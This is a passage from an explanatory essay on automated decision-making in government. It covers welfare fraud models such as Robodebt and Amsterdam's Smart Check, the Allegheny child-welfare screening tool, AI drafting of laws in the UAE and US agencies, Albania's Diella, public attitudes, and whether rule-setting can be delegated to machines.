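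Officials had used averaging before, but they had usually also asked employers for the real figures. Under Robodebt, claimants had to find payslips that were often years old. In 2023 a Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that such averaging did not fit the law. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled against averaging in 2017, but the department neither appealed nor stopped using it. The government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt calculated in this way was invalid. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

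The faults here came from automation. It applied a bad assumption to hundreds of thousands of people, when one official might have applied it to only a few files, and it left claimants rather than the department to correct the errors. Averaging was also easy to understand, and anyone could have found the error by hand from one casual worker's payslips. Critics of learning systems often ask for transparent rules instead. Such rules are easier to challenge in court, but they can still last for years if the officials in charge ignore the people who object.

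### Amsterdam tries to do it properly

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 with scandals like these in mind. At the time, caseworkers decided which welfare applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would select fewer people for investigation, and do so more accurately, while a person still decided every case.

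Amsterdam's developers followed most of the available advice. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how it reached each score, and limited it to 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and previous benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that they also consulted outside experts and gave journalists several versions of the model.

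The city also consulted its Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates. In March 2022, the council told the city to stop the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate and infringed their rights. It also objected to treating age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control. The developers dropped age and some other variables but continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because it was too emotional about the benefits system.

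In an early test, the model wrongly flagged people from non-Western countries almost twice as often as those from Western ones. The figures for the original model in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show that whether it was unfair to non-Dutch applicants in general depended on the measure of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
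| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last measure, the model disadvantaged the Dutch. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted every group to carry the same burden of needless investigations. This was a moral choice made for a good reason, and a more accurate model would not have removed the need for it, since such measures generally conflict. But officials made the choice while building the model, and the elected city council learned about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a councillor, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

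To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to everyone else. This almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, and nobody at the city had checked for bias against parents.

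The corrected model then screened nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding the right people to flag. The bias also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

Some of this reversal could be chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 women and 800 men, and wrongly flagged 132 women and 108 men, which is 22% more women than men. If the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in ten. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reasonably calls the bias analysis inconclusive. It also reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and made fewer false accusations. The journalists' account is more convincing on that point because they published their tests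 and the city ran them on its own data, although the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the Smart Check project in November 2023 because he could not be sure it did not discriminate. The city council later agreed. Smart Check had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the model as out of use but still includes the city's claims that it is fairer and more effective than staff.

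In this case, careful design did not produce a fair or useful system. The city learned this through careful testing before it made the model permanent, which the Dutch tax office and the Australian government had failed to do. It then went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than they hold officials. One reason is that a model can repeat its bias in every case, but the caseworkers' bias still needs to be addressed, and the city has repeatedly postponed its promised report on it.

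Hans de Zwart, who advised the city and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The same methods might have worked better for that purpose, because a mistake would have meant an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation. The city could not have discovered this alternative by measuring fairness between the people Smart Check flagged.

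### A tool with better results

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool has a better record. Since 2016, it has helped staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose eviction model was discussed earlier, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It uses county records to produce a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Staff can ignore most scores, but the highest ones lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrules them.

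The county commissioned an independent evaluation from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford, who reported in 2019 that staff had become moderately better at identifying children who needed further help. There was no large increase in investigations, and the gap between Black and White children in the share of cases opened became smaller. Staff did not become more consistent with one another, although consistency is one of the main advantages people expect from such tools.

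These results describe people and a tool working together. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) calculated that following the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and White children investigated, compared with 9 points when staff made the decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault had made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though they could not see which were which. This is good evidence that human discretion can remove some of a system's errors, although the Kentucky judges' decisions moved towards whatever the recommendation was.

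Critics object to what the tool predicts and how it combines scores. It predicts removal from home as a proxy for harm, but the authorities decide which children to remove, so the tool may learn whom they tend to act against. *The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick et al., 2023) argues that such design choices are policy decisions. For example, a household gets the score of its highest-scoring child. If each child had an independent 10% chance of a very high score, a family with one child would have a 10% chance of receiving one, and a family with three children would have a 27% chance. Scores within a family are not independent, so the real difference is smaller, but larger families are still more likely to receive a very high score.

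The evaluation doesn't answer this objection because it took the county's aims as given. The objection also doesn't show that the county's children would be better off without the tool. A council could keep the tool and change how it combines scores, but its members would first have to know that someone had chosen the current method.

Far fewer people have examined systems that work this well. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that earlier reporting, including its own, concentrated on the worst cases, and parliaments do not hold inquiries into benefits that are paid on time. The number of known scandals is therefore a poor measure of how often automated systems fail. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system works. Rotterdam's officials told Lighthouse Reports that they had never tested whether their fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

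### Thresholds that nobody voted for

These systems mostly applied rules that people had set. None of them decided how generous welfare should be or which children deserved protection. But a system that ranks people needs a cutoff, and the cutoff can itself act as a rule. The Dutch tax office's cutoff was in principle 0.8, Amsterdam's was 0.56, and Allegheny's determined when an investigation became the default.

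If the scores are true probabilities, the cutoff of 0.8 in the earlier housing grants example implies that a needless check is four times as bad as a missed error. By the same arithmetic, Amsterdam's cutoff of 0.56 implies that a needless investigation is about 1.3 times as bad as a missed one, which seems to fit the city's wish to bother fewer people.

Amsterdam's scores were not true probabilities, because just over half of the past cases used in training had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If 7% was also the true share of applications that deserved investigation, and new applications differed from the training cases in no other way, the scores can be converted into probabilities. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27, when half of all cases deserve investigation. With a 7% share, the odds before scoring are 7 to 93, or 0.075.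 Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.096, which is a probability of roughly 9%.

On these assumptions, the city was investigating people who had a 91% chance of having done nothing to justify it. That cutoff would make sense only if missing a case were about ten times as bad as a needless investigation, which is the opposite of what the city had said it wanted. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the cutoff was probably too low and would have been easy to raise.

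Councillors could have debated the cutoff score for investigation without understanding the model. They would have needed to know how many people each possible cutoff would send to investigators, how many of those people would have done nothing wrong, and how many real problems it would miss. Claimants would need the same information to object. In a European city whose fraud model Lighthouse Reports audited, hundreds of people a year were investigated because of their scores, and few of them knew they had been scored.

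## AI drafting of laws and what citizens accept

Amsterdam's cutoff worked as a rule that no councillor had voted for, but people had at least written the welfare law around it. Since 2025, some governments have begun using language models to work on the text of laws and regulations. Officials usually promise that a person will approve the result. The strength of this safeguard depends on what that person can change, how long she has to read the text and who can hold her responsible.

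### The Emirates' legislative system

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to write new laws and revise old ones, according to *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), a note by the law firm Akin Gump. A new cabinet unit, the Regulatory Intelligence Office, runs the project. The planned system would link legislation to court judgments and data from public services, track how laws affect people, and suggest changes.

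*The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025), the UAE cabinet's own account, explains that the country's regulations have multiplied and sometimes repeat or overlap one another. The government hopes to simulate a rule's effects before issuing it and to measure them afterwards. The account says "human legislators" will approve and issue every rule. *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, reports that a January 2026 white paper also says people will decide "at every critical point".

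In November 2026 Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said that the system was still in development and that the government hoped to open it to public bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). It is meant to find gaps in the law, propose drafts for specialists to review, and speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%, which would cut a ten-month process to three months. Saving time on searching old statutes for conflicts would harm nobody, but saving it on consultation would give the people a rule affects less chance to object.

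On paper, the Emirati system drafts rules for people to rewrite, which puts it near the advisory end of the scale. Some of its work, such as finding laws that contradict each other, has little to do with values, though someone still has to decide which law should give way. Values enter more openly when the system measures success. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* reports that the system would check new laws against defined metrics, and that policymakers might then make "local adjustments". Al Hammadi wants to judge laws by their effect on people's quality of life. Whoever decides how to measure quality of life will influence every later adjustment.

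Human approval also means less in the Emirates than it would in a democracy. The Federal National Council, the country's closest equivalent to a parliament, is advisory, and the rulers of the seven emirates appoint half its members. Residents who dislike a law cannot vote out the people who issued it, whether or not AI helped draft it. The new system would collect the public's opinions as data, without giving residents a chance to respond.

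### Drafting and cutting regulations in Washington

Federal agencies write most of the detailed rules that bind Americans. An agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite public comment and give reasons for the final version, and a court can overturn the rule if the reasons are inadequate. The same usually applies to repealing a rule.

In July 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, planned to run about 200,000 federal regulations through an AI tool. They expected it to find roughly 100,000 that could be eliminated, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Public Citizen's *WaPo*. This matched the administration's goal of removing half of all regulations, so they seem to have decided what result they wanted before the tool had processed most of the rules.

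The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), whose rules govern public housing and rent assistance, used a tool called SweetREX to label each rule "keep", "delete" or "partial delete". Lawyers then reviewed the suggestions and staff made the final decision, according to FedScoop's report on documents released under freedom of information law. However, the Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* adds that the agency presumed the tool's recommendations correct and required staff who disagreed to justify themselves in writing. Staff with many rules to review could therefore accept a proposed deletion much faster than they could reject it.

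The tool's speed made its work harder to check. It made decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations in under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. If a lawyer needed half an hour to check each section, keeping up would have taken about seven lawyers working full time. Checking mattered because the tool sometimes misread the law, as the headline indicates.

People had also set the tool's aim. HUD (2026), a set of the released documents, gives the goal as eliminating provisions that may be overreach or "impose unnecessary burdens". A rule requiring landlords to give 30 days' notice before an eviction would burden the landlord and protect the tenant. A system told to look for burdens will find the burden on the landlord more readily than the protection for the tenant. According to the same documents, the tool would sort public comments on a proposed rule into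 arguments, the legal team would select which to use, and a draft of the final rule would arrive by email within minutes.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini model to write regulations faster. A presenter had told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, and the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted complete drafts ready for White House review within 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. When the presenter gave Gemini a topic from the audience, it produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the law.

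The rest of such a document is mostly the preamble, in which the agency explains its reasons. The presenter reportedly called this part "word salad", but courts rely on it to judge whether an agency considered a rule properly. If officials decide what they want and a model then writes the justification, the preamble may be persuasive without explaining why anyone chose the rule. Human lawyers also write justifications after the fact, but they usually work for the people who made the decision and can tell them when no good reason exists.

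It is hard to say how much of this had reached the law by late 2026. The transportation department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished when ProPublica reported on it. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* summarises a news report that several agencies were using or testing AI, chiefly to manage public comments. In the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling writes that agencies use AI to write regulations but don't acknowledge it in specific cases. Without that acknowledgement, someone who wanted to challenge a rule because a machine had made the policy choice would not know which rule to challenge.

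Formally, all these tools advise or draft, but SweetREX came closer to choosing rules subject to approval, because it reversed the burden of proof. Staff cuts can have a similar effect. With fewer people to read the drafts, an agency can move from a machine that drafts to one that in effect decides, without anyone announcing the change. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because of the cuts.

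### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a software assistant depicted as a woman in traditional dress, as the minister who would take over public procurement. Diella had previously helped citizens obtain documents on a government website. Rama promised that decisions on tenders would gradually pass to it and that this would rid them of corruption.

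The title of minister exaggerates Diella's legal position. The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, and the opposition argued that the constitution allows only people to be ministers. It is unclear which tenders, if any, Diella has decided. If the promise were kept in full, Diella would come much closer to making final decisions than the Emirati or American systems, but it would only be applying rules. It would choose the best bid for a road under existing procurement law, without deciding whether the money should go to roads or to housing.

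The case for using a machine here is still reasonable, because a program has no family ties to the bidders. But someone chooses the criteria for scoring bids and can change them, so a bidder who once bribed the official in charge of a tender might now try to bribe whoever sets the criteria.

### What people say they would accept

Some early polls suggested that many people would welcome machines in power. In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving the seats to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of British respondents were against.

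Such a question measures annoyance with politicians as much as confidence in machines. It was also asked before most people had used a language model, and respondents had to imagine what the AI would do with its seats. When researchers describe the machine's role more carefully, support depends heavily on it. In a 2020 experiment with 572 people, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich described European Union decisions made by politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. Participants tended to regard decision-making by the AI system alone as illegitimate. They rated the process and results of joint decision-making about as highly as those of politicians alone, but thought it gave citizens less of a say.

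In *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (2024), Tessa Haesevoets and colleagues also found that British respondents wanted AI to have much less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it to give advice. Respondents considered AI less suitable for ideologically charged decisions. This counts against letting machines set the rules of social policy, because who deserves help from the state is a highly ideological question.

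More recent findings are similar. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. Most thought AI should play no role in deciding how to govern the country, but a clear majority would let it help search for fraud in benefit claims. This is surprising after the Dutch and Australian scandals, because fraud detection has done most of the documented damage. Respondents may have thought of fraud detection as a technical job.

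People are wary of AI even when it only helps run the discussion. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) told a representative sample of 1,850 Germans about public deliberation in which either AI or people would handle tasks such as moderation. Those who read about AI were less willing to take part and expected the discussion to be worse. But participants who used the Habermas Machine slightly preferred its statements to those of human mediators. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but people may well object less to a system they have tried.

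The most consistent finding, and the hardest to apply, is that respondents prefer AI that advises officials to AI that makes the decisions. Respondents who approve of AI that "advises" probably imagine an official who reads the advice and thinks it over. They might answer differently if told that the official had to write a memo each time he disagreed.

### Accepting a rule and having reason to

Surveys measure perceived legitimacy, which is whether people accept a rule or the authority behind it. In another sense, a rule is legitimate if people have good reason to accept it. People can accept a rule without good reason, or reject one they have good reason to accept. Many Australians, for example, paid Robodebt demands that the government later admitted were invalid. A ministry could also raise its approval ratings by hiding how a rule works.

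People may also reject a fair rule because of a rumour about it or because they dislike whoever proposed it. If 70% of a city's residents opposed a machine-drafted housing rule but could not tell it from a human draft in a blind comparison, their opposition would reflect the reputation of machines rather than the rule itself.

Acceptance is still worth measuring. A rule that people resent is harder to enforce, and in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment, those who received transfers produced less when someone else had imposed the rule. Acceptance is also some evidence of legitimacy, since people who live under a rule may notice faults that its drafters missed. How strong that evidence is depends on how people formed their opinions. Habermas asked what people could accept after a practical discussion, whereas a respondent to an online survey may spend ten seconds on the question.

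Philosophers disagree about whether good results would be enough to make a machine's rules legitimate. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people do better, by their own reasons, when they follow its directives than when they rely on their own judgement. A machine that set better housing rules than the council might pass that test. David Estlund replies to arguments of this kind that knowing better than other people does not give anyone the right to rule them. For example, a doctor who knows more about diet than her neighbours has no right to decide what they eat.

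Estlund's point seems right for rules that rank people's claims, because people dispute whether a machine has superior knowledge of how to rank them. Two residents can agree that a system predicts homelessness better than any official and still disagree about whether families should come first. Someone has to settle the matter in a way the losing side can accept, and elections do this partly by giving the losers another chance.

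### Delegating to a machine, as to a central bank

A common argument is that authority needs a person who can be questioned and removed. A tenant refused a grant can ask her councillor why the rule favours others. If his answer is poor, she can campaign against him, and the prospect of losing his seat gives him a reason to listen. A machine can also produce an answer, but that answer need not describe how it arrived at the rule, and the threat of being switched off gives it no reason to do better.

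The best reply is that democracies already give power to people nobody elected. In Britain, the government sets the Bank of England an inflation target of 2%, and a committee of experts chooses the interest rate. Voters can't remove the committee, but members of parliament question it in public, and the governor has to explain in an open letter if inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US central bank, suggested in 1997 that independent experts could take over some tax policy too. If an elected body may delegate to a committee, it is hard to see why it should be barred from delegating to a machine.

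*Artificially Intelligent Regulation* (Cuéllar and Huq, 2022) describes a possible law of this kind, in which the legislature enacts a learning algorithm as the rule itself, for example to select families for refugee resettlement, and the algorithm updates as conditions change. For the housing grants, a city might order a system to prevent as much homelessness as possible, counting each family twice. In March the system might offer grants to anyone whose risk would fall by at least 15 percentage points. By September, with rents rising and more people applying, it might require 22. A woman whose risk would fall by 18 points would then qualify in the spring but not in the autumn, even though the council had not met to change the threshold.

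This goes further than drafting, because each new threshold takes effect without a vote. Cuéllar and Huq see advantages in this. Legislators would have to state their aim precisely enough for a computer to act on, which would expose their trade-offs. The law could adapt without a new bill, and officials would have less room to bend it towards their own preferences or those of an industry. They also argue that human judgement would remain but move to the earlier stage of choosing the goals and the data, where the public may find it harder to see. An algorithm for refugees, for example, would probably come from engineers with little understanding of refugees' lives.

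The comparison with a central bank supports this kind of delegation only up to a point. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should delegate only where the goal is clear and society's preferences are settled, and should keep major choices about distribution for themselves. Benefit rules hardly meet these conditions, because distribution is their whole purpose. Central banking meets them better, though not perfectly, since a rise in interest rates helps savers at the expense of people with mortgages. A council could delegate the threshold once it had decided to count each family twice, but if it delegated that decision too, it would hand over the question that voters disagree about.

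A legislature could also name an official to answer for the machine, just as the governor answers for the interest rate. That would give tenants somebody to question and remove. It would work badly if the official could not explain the threshold, because she would take the blame for a decision she neither made nor understood. She would need the power to suspend the system and enough knowledge to tell when she should.

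Replacing the machine could be harder than replacing a central bank governor, because other economists know how to do the governor's job. Cuéllar and Huq warn that a law that keeps adapting might let a majority keep governing long after it has left office, since later legislators would have less influence over how officials apply it. Those legislators could repeal the law, but they would need people able to write and run a replacement. The US transportation department, which planned to have Gemini do most of its drafting, had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in the first year of Trump's second term, including more than 100 lawyers.
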